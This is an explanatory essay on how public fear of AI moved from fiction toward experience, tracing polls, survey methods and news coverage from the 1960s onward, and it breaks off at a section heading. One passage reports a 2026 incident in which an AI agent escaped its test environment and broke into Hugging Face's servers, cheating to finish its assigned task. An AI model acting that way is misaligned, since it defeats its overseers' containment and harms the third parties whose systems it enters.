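# How public fears about AI moved from fiction to experience, and what that means for support for safety measures

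## What is being compared, and how opinion is measured

Pollsters have asked people about computers since the 1960s, and later about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that does work once thought to need a human mind. People now cite the answers in debates over safety measures, meaning specific policies intended to reduce AI risk, such as required testing, independent standards, a pause in development or a ban. Most of the polling covers the United States, so "the public" in these findings usually means American adults.

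According to a common account, people once feared AI because of films and now fear it because of what they see it do.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All* says science fiction writers laid the groundwork for fear of AI, which films and television then fed. A commentary from USC Annenberg, a communication school, says the world knew almost nothing of AI "beyond fictional versions like HAL or Skynet" until chatbots arrived. (HAL is the ship's computer that kills crew members in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet is the military network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.) Other sources describe the shift from fiction to experience. The trade-press article *Public Anxiety Surges as AI Integration Outpaces Trust, New Poll Finds* links a "deepening sense of unease" to AI's move out of science fiction and into daily life, and Pew Research Center's *Americans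 and AI 2026* opens by calling AI "no longer a futuristic concept".

That last point is plainly true of the technology, but it doesn't follow that the fear has a new source. According to the INSEAD article itself, many people in the 1960s worried about robots taking human work, which suggests that the early fears didn't all come from films.

### Terms

Framing means describing an issue so that some of its aspects stand out. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces a much-used 1993 definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman. A writer who frames something selects parts of "a perceived reality" and makes them prominent, and so promotes a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. Of these, the remedy matters most here. If a writer frames AI as a threat to jobs, the cause is employers replacing staff, and the obvious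 remedies are retraining or labour law. A pause starts to look reasonable if the writer instead describes a threat to human survival, caused by a developer losing control of a system.

A framing of AI danger is fiction-driven when its images and plot, such as a robot uprising, come from novels, films or television. It is experience-driven when it is based on events that people have lived through, seen among people they know or read about in the news.

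Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Present harms are damage that people already attribute to AI, such as lost jobs, deception, bias, or injury to someone who relied on a chatbot. Fears about either can draw on fiction or experience. Someone can argue that existential risk is real by citing a news report about a system that escaped its test environment, and someone else can describe a layoff in language from fiction, as the machines taking over.

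Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others. It can differ greatly from how worried they say they are when a pollster raises the issue. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two months earlier, Gallup (2026) had asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and less than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup classified under the advancement of computers or technology. Some people thinking of AI may have said "jobs" and been counted in another category. Still, a person can sincerely tell a pollster that AI might end humanity and vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

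### Experience, and events that look like films

"What they see it do" combines three kinds of experience: a person's own use of AI, what happens to people they know, and events in the news.

Many Americans now use AI themselves. In Change Research's February 2026 survey of 1,741 voters, *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, 58% said AI had made their life noticeably different from a few years earlier. People who use AI don't necessarily trust it, though. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans used AI for research, while 21% thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time.

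Fears about work show why it helps to keep the kinds of fear separate. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. In Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), the figure for the whole household is 53%. And 79% told Gallup that AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country over ten years. The exact gaps between these figures don't mean much, because the questions and the groups surveyed differ. Saad's question is about "technology" and covers only workers, and the last figure is for a forecast, which a person could make without being worried. But no one observes the national labour market in person, so people who expect losses across the country are relying on news reports or extrapolating from the few people they know.

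News reports of real events also draw on fiction. In July 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within days the event had the nickname "Skynet Day". ABC News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an Associated Press story, explained the break-in with references to *The Terminator*, HAL and the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* that learn to open a door. The story added that the Skynet of the films is not at hand.

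Even a single word can suggest a fictional plot, as when headlines said the agent had gone "rogue", which implies rebellion. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected the word because the agent was pursuing its assigned task and cheated to finish it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it as a description of behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not as a claim that the machine had malicious goals of its own.

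An answer like "Skynet" in a 2026 survey is hard to classify. The respondent may have got the fear from The Terminator, or may have got it from the news and used a name from the film to describe it.

### Three tests

If the common account is right, people asked to name their fears about AI in their own words, without a list of options, should mostly mention robots and takeovers in early surveys and things that AI has actually done in recent ones. Frequent early mentions of unemployment and surveillance would count against the account, as would frequent recent mentions of extinction that no event had prompted. The comparison also depends on how the questions were asked. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey in which 960 Americans, asked about specific uses of AI, named "a rich array of perceived risks", whereas earlier research had suggested that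 many people know only a narrow set. A list of fears can grow longer because the public has learned something or because the question became more concrete.

Exposure to fiction should also be correlated with fear, and ideally cause it. If keen viewers of science fiction turn out to be more afraid, the films may have frightened them, or anxious people may like that sort of film. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning what people watch, but they can't easily find people with no exposure to these stories. Plenty of people who have never seen *The Terminator* know what happens in it, and a comparison of viewers with non-viewers would miss any effect that reached both.

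Exposure to AI should raise fear if fear now comes from experience. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. This supports the account only weakly, because it is a correlation between countries, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides AI use. Within each country, AI users could still be less afraid than non-users. If so, a defender of the account would have to drop personal use as the source of the fear and attribute it instead to friends' bad experiences and the news.

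### Reading a poll

A pollster draws a probability sample at random from the population. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, often for small rewards, and some members click through without reading. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 opt-in respondents four trap questions about things that virtually no one has done. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions.

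Bogus answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most, because a few per cent of respondents carelessly answering yes can outnumber the people who actually hold the opinion. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Mercer found that people who failed the checks were especially likely to claim to be under 30, so high opt-in estimates of how many young people hold an extreme view of AI deserve suspicion. Opt-in samples are also less accurate on ordinary questions, though the difference is smaller. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* bases the finding in its title on a 2021 comparison of three samples of each type.

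Even when polls have good samples, comparing their results can be misleading if they asked their questions differently. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes how pollsters asked voters after the 2008 presidential election which issue had mattered most to them. Of those who heard a list of options, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. Of the second group, 43% gave an answer that wasn't on the list. Similarly, an AI poll that offers "human extinction" as an option can't show how many people would have thought of it themselves.

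Unprompted answers also have problems. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* notes that many people leave such questions blank and that the remaining answers vary in quality. Earlier questions also affect the answers, so more people will mention killer robots if the survey has already asked about them.

People will offer opinions on things they know nothing about, which matters for polls on AI bills that few voters have heard of. Kalton and Schuman's 1982 review, *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describes experiments in which 30% of respondents expressed a view on obscure proposed laws. The share fell to 10% or less when interviewers explicitly offered "no opinion" as a choice.

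Offering a middle option has a similar effect. In the experiments that Kalton and Schuman review, it raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 points in one series and by 15 to 49 in another. Roser, who compared five American surveys, notes that 37% chose the middle answer in a recent Pew poll. A poll may therefore find little enthusiasm or alarm partly because it offered an answer between them. It is less clear whether adding a middle option changes the ratio of critics to supporters. The ratio held steady in one set of experiments but shifted in two of the three that Kalton and colleagues ran with three-point scales.

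To measure a trend, pollsters should keep the question wording identical, but they don't always do so. When Pew began asking in 2021 whether AI made people more excited or more concerned, its question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. The later version uses "artificial intelligence (AI)" and drops the explanation. The answer options stayed the same, and Pew reports the results as one trend, but a little of the change since 2021 could come from the new wording.

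Mentioning a policy's downsides can move answers much further. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Support for pausing AI, when measured by a question that mentions no downsides, might also be lower if the question included them.

### Reading a survey experiment

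Survey experiments use this sensitivity to wording. The researcher gives randomly chosen groups different texts and then asks everyone the same question. Because the groups are chosen at random, they should be alike in age, politics and taste in films, apart from chance differences. Any difference in their answers too large to be chance can then be attributed to the text.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A researcher gives 500 people a neutral paragraph about AI and another 500 a paragraph about AI and human survival, then asks all of them whether they support independent safety standards. In the neutral group 300 people say yes, or 60%. In the survival group 330 do, or 66%. The difference is 6 percentage points, and the margin of error shows how much of it luck could explain. The formula for two independent groups, from Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences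 in Polls*, gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{500}+\frac{0.66\times 0.34}{500}}\approx 0.0597$$

or just under 6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 0.03 to 11.97 points. It excludes zero, barely. Had one supporter in the survival group said no instead, the result would have missed the usual standard. The paragraph probably does something, but the data fit a trivial effect about as well as one of 12 points.

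Overlapping ranges do not show that two groups are the same, though they are often read that way. The margins of error for these groups are 4.3 and 4.2 points, and their ranges overlap. But for chance to explain the gap, it would have to push the two results in opposite directions at once, which is less likely than either push alone. Franklin notes that when two groups have equal margins, the margin for the difference between them is 1.41 times as large as each group's margin, not twice as large.

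Real surveys are usually less precise than the formula suggests. Pollsters weight their data, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, and this widens the margin of error. In an example from Langer Research Associates' online calculator, *MoE Machine*, weighting reduces a sample of 1,000 to an effective size of 667. The same loss would widen the invented experiment's margin to 7.3 points, making its 6-point effect indistinguishable from zero. With 50,000 people in each group, by contrast, even a politically negligible difference of one point would be statistically significant.

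Many survey experiments use opt-in panels. Random assignment still makes the two groups comparable, so the 6-point difference can be accurate for the people who took part even if the 60% is a poor estimate for the country. But the size of the effect may differ in the wider population. A review by Langer Research Associates (2026) quotes a finding by Pape and Price that changes in question wording matter less in probability panels than in opt-in ones. The effect may also be temporary, because respondents who answer a minute after reading a paragraph about extinction still have it in mind. To find out whether it lasts, researchers have to ask the same people again weeks later.

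## Before 2010: computer surveys and online forums

In May 1963 interviewers questioned a cross-section of 3,000 Americans about computers, which few of them had ever seen. Robert S. Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for the computer maker IBM, described the broad findings in *The Computer's Public Image*, an article in the December 1966 issue of the trade magazine Datamation. Most people thought computers were exciting and useful, but there was also an undercurrent of unease. Lee traced it mainly to the idea of "some sort of science-fiction machine" that could do the work of the human mind, and wrote that the threat to jobs was not central. The survey is the best early evidence for the common account.

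The interviews for Lee's survey took place in 1963, but his academic paper on it came out only in 1970. The abstract of Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983) mistakes the publication date for the date of the interviews. *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) gives 1963, as Lee himself does. The date matters for judging whether films gave people the idea of a thinking machine. HAL reached cinemas in 1968 and the Terminator in 1984, so neither can have given that idea to people interviewed in 1963.

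### The useful tool and the thinking machine

The people in Lee's survey rated how far they agreed with a series of statements about computers, and Lee looked at which answers went together. *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (Noble and O'Connor, 1986) summarises the result as two independent sets of beliefs. One is that the computer is a tool for human purposes, which helps businesses, speeds up science and guides spacecraft. The other is that it is a more or less autonomous thing that thinks.

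"Independent" here means that knowing how useful someone thinks computers are doesn't help you predict whether the idea of a thinking machine disturbs them. Many people were presumably both enthusiastic and fearful, so Lee had not found two separate camps. The abstract of Morrison's article obscures this overlap when it describes computers as regarded "either" as beneficial tools or as awesome thinking machines.

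In Lee's reading, people were disturbed by a loss of rank. Copernicus had moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin had put humans among the animals, and Freud had argued that people are not fully masters of their own minds. Now a machine seemed able to do the one thing people had thought only they could do, and they felt inferior to it. Lee doesn't report that anyone expected computers to attack.

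Lee attributed much of the unease to misunderstanding. People believed that a computer could solve any problem and that its answers were always right. They saw the machine but not the programmers who told it what to do. Lee admitted that the computer industry, in its enthusiasm, might have encouraged some of this misunderstanding.

There are reasons to be careful with his conclusion. The *Datamation* article doesn't show how many people were uneasy, because it gives almost no percentages. Lee had presented the figures at conferences in 1964. IBM also had a commercial interest in the finding that jobs were not the problem. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, which describes the historian Charles Yood's research in IBM's archives, reports that the industry had run a public relations campaign, including testimony to Congress, against the belief that computers destroyed jobs. Lee's claim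 is also only about the cause of one kind of unease, and plenty of Americans could have feared for their jobs without feeling that unease.

The wording of the questions may also have encouraged people to see computers as thinking machines. Noble and O'Connor reused statements from Lee's questionnaire and one other study, and one of those statements calls computers "electronic brain machines". If that phrase came from Lee, his interviewers were suggesting the very idea they wanted to measure.

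We also can't tell from the phrase "science-fiction machine" where people got the idea. Lee wrote that most of them knew computers from newspaper stories and television events such as election broadcasts, and he doesn't mention films. Yood found that the press of the 1950s was full of "mechanical brains" that worked faster than people and never tired. One of the decade's best-known computer films, *Desk Set* (1957), is about job loss. A television network installs a computer, which dismisses the research department, the head of the network and the engineer who brought it in. An American in 1963 could easily have got the idea of thinking machines from the news and the idea of job loss from films.

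People feared losing work to computers without much evidence from the workplace. Penn State cites a 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies that had installed a large computer. Of 2,800 affected employees, nine lost their jobs. The number is a little misleading, because some firms moved people to other departments or waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant. But Yood also describes how employees could become frightened before any layoff. Companies sent in efficiency experts to see which tasks a machine could take over, and employees had to explain the dullest parts of their jobs to them. Managers promised that nobody would lose their job, but the staff didn't believe them.

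Lee found that among college-educated people without technical training, those who encountered computers indirectly, through their work or acquaintances, were less uneasy about them than those who did not. People who used computers directly felt almost no unease. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had found that about 60 users of an early shared computer at MIT showed few anxieties about it and rarely thought of it as human. He expected the public's unease to pass as computers became ordinary.

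Lee doubted that the pattern would hold once non-technical people used programs that adapted to them and held a conversation. His doubt seems reasonable even on his own evidence. A payroll clerk who works with a computer soon learns that it doesn't think, but it's less clear what the clerk would learn from one that could hold a conversation.

### Bills, files and jobs in Canada

Canada's Department of Communications commissioned a study to find out whether people would accept computer services in their homes. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (Social Survey Research Centre, 1972) reports a survey of 1,030 people across the country in June 1971. Unlike Lee's article, it includes many percentages.

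| Statement about computers | Agreed |
|---|---|
| They will cause unemployment | 70% |
| They make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62% |
| They will make people think less | 55% |
| They will cause violations of confidentiality | 53% |
| There is almost no limit to what they can do | 53% |
| People are going too far in using them | 43% |
| They will make life more complicated | 40% |
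| They threaten personal privacy | 37% |
| They can make some important decisions better than people | 35% |
| They threaten family life | 28% |
| They will take over our personal lives | 28% |
| They can think the way humans can | 14% |

The most common fears were about work and about being treated as a number. The least common was fear of a thinking machine, an idea that 77% of Canadians rejected outright. When interviewers offered three descriptions of a computer, 60% chose a very efficient mathematical machine, 19% another appliance and 16% an intelligent machine. Fewer than half of that last group, or 7% of the whole sample, thought a computer was more intelligent than the average person.

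These results seem to count against the idea that early fears came from science fiction, though the table also shows some awe. Half the country saw almost no limit to what computers could do, and a third would trust them more than people with some decisions. The statement that computers "will take over our personal lives" is hard to interpret, because someone who agreed might have been thinking of a machine in charge or of a life dominated by bills and account numbers.

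The interviewers supplied all these statements and didn't ask about human survival, so the table can't show that nobody feared for it. The nearest thing to unprompted answers comes from discussion groups that the researchers held in Toronto and Montreal in late 1970, before they wrote the questionnaire. They held four groups, normally of ten people each, and also interviewed a dozen young people individually. The adults worried that minds would waste away without exercise, that they wouldn't keep up with the technology and that they wouldn't know what to do with more free time. Women feared that a home computer would make them redundant as housewives or come between them and their families. A fear of "robots" taking over came up in Montreal, but the researchers list it after five others and don't say how many people mentioned it.

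People in Toronto had also described robots they wanted. When asked how they would like help with their lives, women imagined a robot-like machine that polished floors or did the ironing, and men wanted one to mow the lawn or shovel snow.

The kidnappings by the separatist FLQ, which were happening at the time, influenced the Montreal discussions. Some people there feared that automation would produce a core of unemployed graduates who would become determined revolutionaries. That fear probably came more from the news that autumn than from any novel.

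Prompting affected answers in Canada, as it does in modern polls. The Toronto groups showed little concern about privacy, because many participants assumed that credit bureaux and the tax authorities already had their details. But when interviewers suggested that computers would violate confidentiality, 53% of the national sample agreed. The groups were too small for a strict comparison, but the gap is what you'd expect if many people have a worry they don't think to mention.

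The same study contains an early test of whether experience goes with fear. The researchers scored everyone on the nine statements they considered most emotionally loaded, including those about unemployment, privacy, family life and becoming numbers. In the Social Survey Research Centre's companion volume of tables, 24% of the group with the least fearful scores said they had direct contact with a computer, against 11% of the most fearful. But 19% of the least fearful said that they or their family had had trouble with computer errors in bills, subscriptions or credit, and the share rose steadily to 37% among the most fearful.

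The 18-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. The two groups had only 166 and 174 people, but the margin of error for the difference is about 9 points if we treat the sample as a simple random one. Wrong bills may have made people afraid of computers, or people who already disliked computers may have been quicker to blame them for a wrong bill. Occupation doesn't seem to explain the gap, since professionals and managers reported more errors than blue-collar workers did but were less fearful. Either way, some fear of computers in 1971 was associated with things people believed had happened to them, mostly billing errors.

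Fear of unemployment had a less obvious connection with experience. It was higher among women (78%) than men (62%), and in families with incomes under $5,000 (73%) than in those with $12,000 or more (57%). Among men it barely changed with age. The researchers also looked for the characteristics that best predicted a more general fear of depersonalisation and loss of control. This fear was strongest among people outside the mainstream of employment, many of whom had no job that a computer could take, if they also expected computers to change their children's lives greatly and worried about leaks of personal information.

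### Credit records and election forecasts

Americans gave similar answers in 1971, when the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), a body of computing associations, ran a national survey with *Time* magazine. Reese and colleagues report that a little over half of the sample thought computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent, while a larger share believed computers would improve life. The journal *Computer* covered what was almost certainly the same survey under the headline *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972). As in Lee's interviews eight years earlier, respondents expressed both hope and unease, but the unease now included how organisations with computers treated people.

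Four years later, a hobbyist magazine tried to repeat some of the questions. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reports answers from 843 people in the United States and Germany, collected between February and July 1975. The respondents chose to take part, and a third of them had training or experience in computing, so their answers can't be taken as representative of the public in either country.

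The article also describes its sample incorrectly. Ahl writes in the opening pages that young people and students made up 36% of the respondents, but the results table counts 543 young people and 300 adults, which makes the young 64% and the adults 36%. Someone seems to have swapped the two figures. Creative Computing had also printed the questionnaire as a classroom exercise, telling each student to fill in one copy and use another to interview an adult. Some of the young respondents may have come from that exercise.

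In the AFIPS survey, 54% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number. In 1975 only 37% of adults did, which Ahl emphasised as a positive shift in attitude. The drop could just as well have come from replacing a national sample with readers and friends of a computer magazine. But friendlier respondents would not explain why the share who thought storing credit ratings was a worthwhile use of computers fell from 75% to 64%.

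Ahl guessed that the adults who objected to credit data banks had run into trouble with them, or had friends who had. The results partly fit his guess, since 13% of adults objected, compared with 8% of young people, most of whom had never applied for credit. But the two groups approved in equal numbers, and the survey didn't ask anyone about their own credit record.

Creative Computing's text and table disagree about how many people thought computers would make up for the jobs they eliminated. The text gives 70% of adults and 61% of young people, while the table gives 62.5% and 40%. The table is probably right, because the text's figures are suspiciously close to the table's figures for the previous question. If so, young people were much more doubtful than adults, with 29% rejecting the statement compared with 16% of adults.

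Even so, most of these adults expected no net loss of jobs, while 70% of Canadians had expected computers to cause unemployment. These findings are partly compatible, since computers could put some people out of work and create as many jobs for others. People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them, and the Canadians heard a pessimistic statement while the magazine's respondents heard an optimistic one. Neither percentage is therefore a good estimate of how many people were worried.

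In the same issue of Datamation that carried Lee's article, the economist Martin Gainsbrugh offered a reason why job fears outlast good employment figures. Job losses from machines tend to occur at a single firm or in one industry, where everyone can see them and newspapers write about them, while the new jobs appear in small numbers all over the economy. He thought automation had so far added little to American unemployment, and that women and teenagers entering the labour market explained more of it. People who read about a closed office but not about the new jobs elsewhere would conclude otherwise, based on the news rather than their own experience.

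The 1975 survey also asked about elections, which Ahl believed no earlier survey had done. About 48% of adults and 44% of young people agreed that "computer polls and predictions" influence who wins. Ahl took this to mean that nearly half the respondents felt a computer swaying their own votes. But they had only agreed to a statement about the outcome, and people readily believe that forecasts influence other voters. Still, the worry concerned something they had watched. Lee had named election broadcasts as one of the few places where ordinary Americans came across computers.

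By the end of the 1970s, pollsters routinely asked about privacy. *Public Concerned About Privacy* (1979) summarised a Louis Harris survey from that year, in which two in three Americans were concerned about the threat from computer data banks held by business and government. The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported on a Harris survey, apparently the same one, in which 60% thought computers had improved the quality of American life and slightly more than half saw a threat to privacy. About 80% thought computers made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly.

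In early 1984 Reese and colleagues interviewed 1,076 Texans by telephone, using randomly generated numbers. Of these, 52% agreed that the government would be able to invade people's privacy with new communication technology. This figure can't be compared directly with the 37% of Canadians who saw a threat to privacy in 1971, because the countries and questions were different, and the Texans were answering about cable systems and video recorders as well as computers. But the surveys do show that large numbers of people feared databases before the personal computer was common. They were afraid of how someone, usually a government or a company, would use the machines, rather than of the machines themselves.

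### Had the fears changed by 1983?

Morrison's Australian survey appears to contradict the common account. Respondents were most concerned that computers would take jobs, dehumanise people and control their lives. Morrison suggested that attitudes might have changed over the previous decade. If so, fears of science-fiction machines had given way to more ordinary worries by the early 1980s, some forty years before chatbots.

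The change is hard to establish from these two surveys. The interviews were twenty years apart, not ten. Lee questioned a cross-section of Americans, while Morrison's respondents, according to Noble and O'Connor, were students at the University of New England in New South Wales. A difference in their answers could come from the date, the country or the fact that one group was at university.

Morrison relied on factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. Each group, or factor, accounts for some share of the variation in the answers. The largest share belonged to the belief in a beneficial tool in Lee's data, and to the fears about jobs, dehumanisation, reliability and power in Morrison's. A large share means that people differed a great deal on those statements and answered them consistently, not that many people were afraid. A population could produce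 a large factor by splitting evenly over dehumanisation, but could produce none if everyone agreed that computers are dangerous, because the answers wouldn't vary.

The share also depends on what the researchers ask. In the Canadian study of 1971, the Social Survey Research Centre found seven factors that together explained 53% of the variation. Depersonalisation and loss of control explained 17.4%, technological benefits 9.7%, and the idea of the computer as a "supermachine" 4.5%. The pattern that Morrison thought might be new had already appeared twelve years earlier, in a questionnaire with many statements about personal life. In a 1982 study of accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and physicians in Baltimore, which Noble and O'Connor describe, the beneficial tool again came first and dehumanisation second. The order varies with the sample and the questions, and it doesn't show that the public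 stopped fearing thinking machines and started fearing unemployment.

Noble and O'Connor's own survey, from April 1984, gives a better idea of how students and other library users felt about machine minds. They put 15 statements about technology to users of a new computer catalogue at the same Australian university and analysed 271 sets of answers, with low scores meaning agreement. Most people rejected the statement that computers have minds of their own, which the user can't alter. Its average of 5.7 was one of the highest. The statement that computers could serve evil purposes in the wrong hands averaged 3.1, so respondents found human misuse far more believable than a machine with its own will. But they answered at a catalogue terminal, so the sample left out anyone too wary of computers to touch one.

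About 96% of them accepted the catalogue. Many still distrusted computers in general, and those who did said they were less likely to use the catalogue in future. Knowing one useful program had evidently not determined what people thought of computers as a whole, roughly as Lee had suspected.

### Enthusiasts online and the argument against fictional evidence

By 2000, people who thought about superhuman machines for pleasure or for a living were discussing them online. They wrote about human survival, which the computer surveys had ignored, and constantly mentioned films, often to complain about them.

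The computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wide readership in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology were dangerous in a new way because they might copy themselves, and that researchers should give up some lines of work. Joy drew on forecasts by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Despite his technical expertise, he also used fiction to think about the dangers, citing Isaac Asimov's robot stories and the Borg, the part-machine species in *Star Trek*, and he wondered why such stories hadn't worried him sooner.

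The regulars on mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4 were further still from the general public. Extropians was for people who hoped technology would free humans from ageing and other limits. SL4 was named after the top level of a scale of "shock levels", devised by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which ranked how strange a future a person could discuss without alarm. Its members were selected for not being shocked, so their posts are poor evidence of what ordinary people feared.

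In 2004 the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that Yudkowsky had helped to found, launched a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" to coincide with the release of the film *I, Robot*. The film borrows Asimov's three laws, which require a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. The institute wanted the public to worry more about AI, and it used the film's publicity to find an audience for its argument against the comforting belief that rules like these would keep a real machine safe.

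In a blog post of October 2007, Yudkowsky set out the general objection to what he called generalising from fictional evidence. *The Terminator*'s screenwriters chose what Skynet does because it makes a good story, so the film contains no information about what a real machine would do. Most people would accept that, but a vivid story affects their reasoning anyway. They start from the film and adjust, usually too little, and so they argue about whether the machines will rebel when they should be asking what a machine would do and why. Each detail added to a plot makes it less likely to come true as told, but easier to picture and so easier to believe.

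Yudkowsky did not mean this to be reassuring. He thought that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and one of his complaints about films was that they gave machines human motives such as resentment. The argument also applies to comforting stories, since the heroes' victory over Skynet is no better as evidence than Skynet's attack. A story can draw attention to a possibility, and the fear it produces may be correct, but the case for that fear has to rest on reasons independent of the story.

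Yudkowsky also wrote in the post that when he introduced the subject of advanced AI to laypeople, more than half the time they first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. This is weak evidence for the common account. It is one man's recollection, and he may have remembered the annoying conversations best. People who compared AI to a film also weren't necessarily afraid of it, and some may have meant that the idea was too silly to worry about.

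Counting mentions of films in the old archives wouldn't solve this problem, because a search for "Terminator" finds people who fear Skynet, people who mock that fear and people who, like Yudkowsky, wish everyone would stop bringing it up. Nobody knows how many people read the lists without posting, or how many would have found the subject absurd. It's also no surprise that Yudkowsky's acquaintances answered so differently from the Canadians of 1971, since they were replying to someone who had just raised the prospect of superhuman machines, while the Canadians were asked about unemployment, privacy and billing errors.

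## 2010 to 2022: news coverage and the first surveys about AI itself

Few pollsters asked about AI by name before 2015, so researchers studying earlier fears of AI, as distinct from fears of computers, have to use indirect evidence. The longest such record is a newspaper archive.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016. They extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers judged whether the paragraph was about AI, rated it on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

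A paragraph counted as expressing a concern if even one worker marked it. Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI and found that about a fifth of the marked paragraphs didn't express the concern. Requiring two workers to mark a paragraph removed these false alarms but missed 41% of the real cases. They chose the looser rule because some concerns were rare. The looser rule makes a concern look more common than it was, but it would distort a trend only if the workers made more mistakes about some years than others.

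Coverage of AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz couldn't establish why it rose, but they mention new successes with neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, where computer scientists discussed the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, but some worries became more common. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, though the whole archive contained only 231 such mentions. Worry about machines without ethics also grew, partly because journalists reported the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Worry about jobs rose sharply towards the end of the period, while hope that AI would make work easier declined.

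It's hard to tell whether the fear of losing control came from films. Fast and Horvitz's definition of that fear cites Skynet and *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot that escapes its maker, so articles about films and articles about worried computer scientists could both count as examples of it. The newspaper's own keywords linked AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, which would fit the common account. But the share of AI articles that the workers marked as mentioning fiction grew over the period.

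Fast and Horvitz used the newspaper as a "proxy" for public opinion because no other source went back so far. But journalists look for what is new, and they quote experts and company founders more than ordinary people. In article summaries from 1956 to 1986 that mentioned AI or robots, Fast and Horvitz found the first worry about jobs in the early 1980s. A decade earlier, 70% of Canadians had agreed that computers would cause unemployment. The search would have missed earlier stories about "automation", but the gap shows how far article counts can differ from what people believed.

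The tone of the coverage is also a poor guide to public opinion. In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more harm or more good. According to Monmouth University, which later repeated the question, 39% said more harm and 20% said more good. Most of the paper's AI articles with a clear tone in that period were hopeful.

To check whether their result held for ordinary people, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to recognise worries about control and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned AI. These worries rose there too, which gives the result some support. But Reddit's users aren't a cross-section of the public either, and they often discuss news stories, so their posts may partly repeat the coverage.

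News coverage can also spread ideas from fiction to people who never watch it. Nine of the ten British researchers interviewed for *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* mentioned exaggeration in public accounts of their field, and one complained of reporting that treats AI as though "it's from the films".

### Early questions about human survival

In April 2015 Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that artificially intelligent machines could one day threaten humanity's existence. According to Monmouth University (2023), 44% were at least somewhat worried. Of those who answered, 16% were very worried, 28% not too worried and 27% not at all worried.

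Nothing AI systems had done by 2015 obviously explains how much worry the poll found. Warnings from Musk and Hawking might explain it, and so might films. The poll can't separate the effects of the two, and it mentioned the danger to respondents rather than leaving them to raise it.

CBS News (2016) also used a fictional scenario, asking Americans where they would take refuge from a robot army. In response, 32% chose the nearest military base, while 14% said they would stay and welcome their new robot overlords. The question was a joke, but the same poll included a more serious one about whether human or artificial intelligence posed the greater threat to humanity. About two in three said human intelligence and 30% said AI. If the joke came first, it may have affected those answers.

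### Eight stories about AI in Britain

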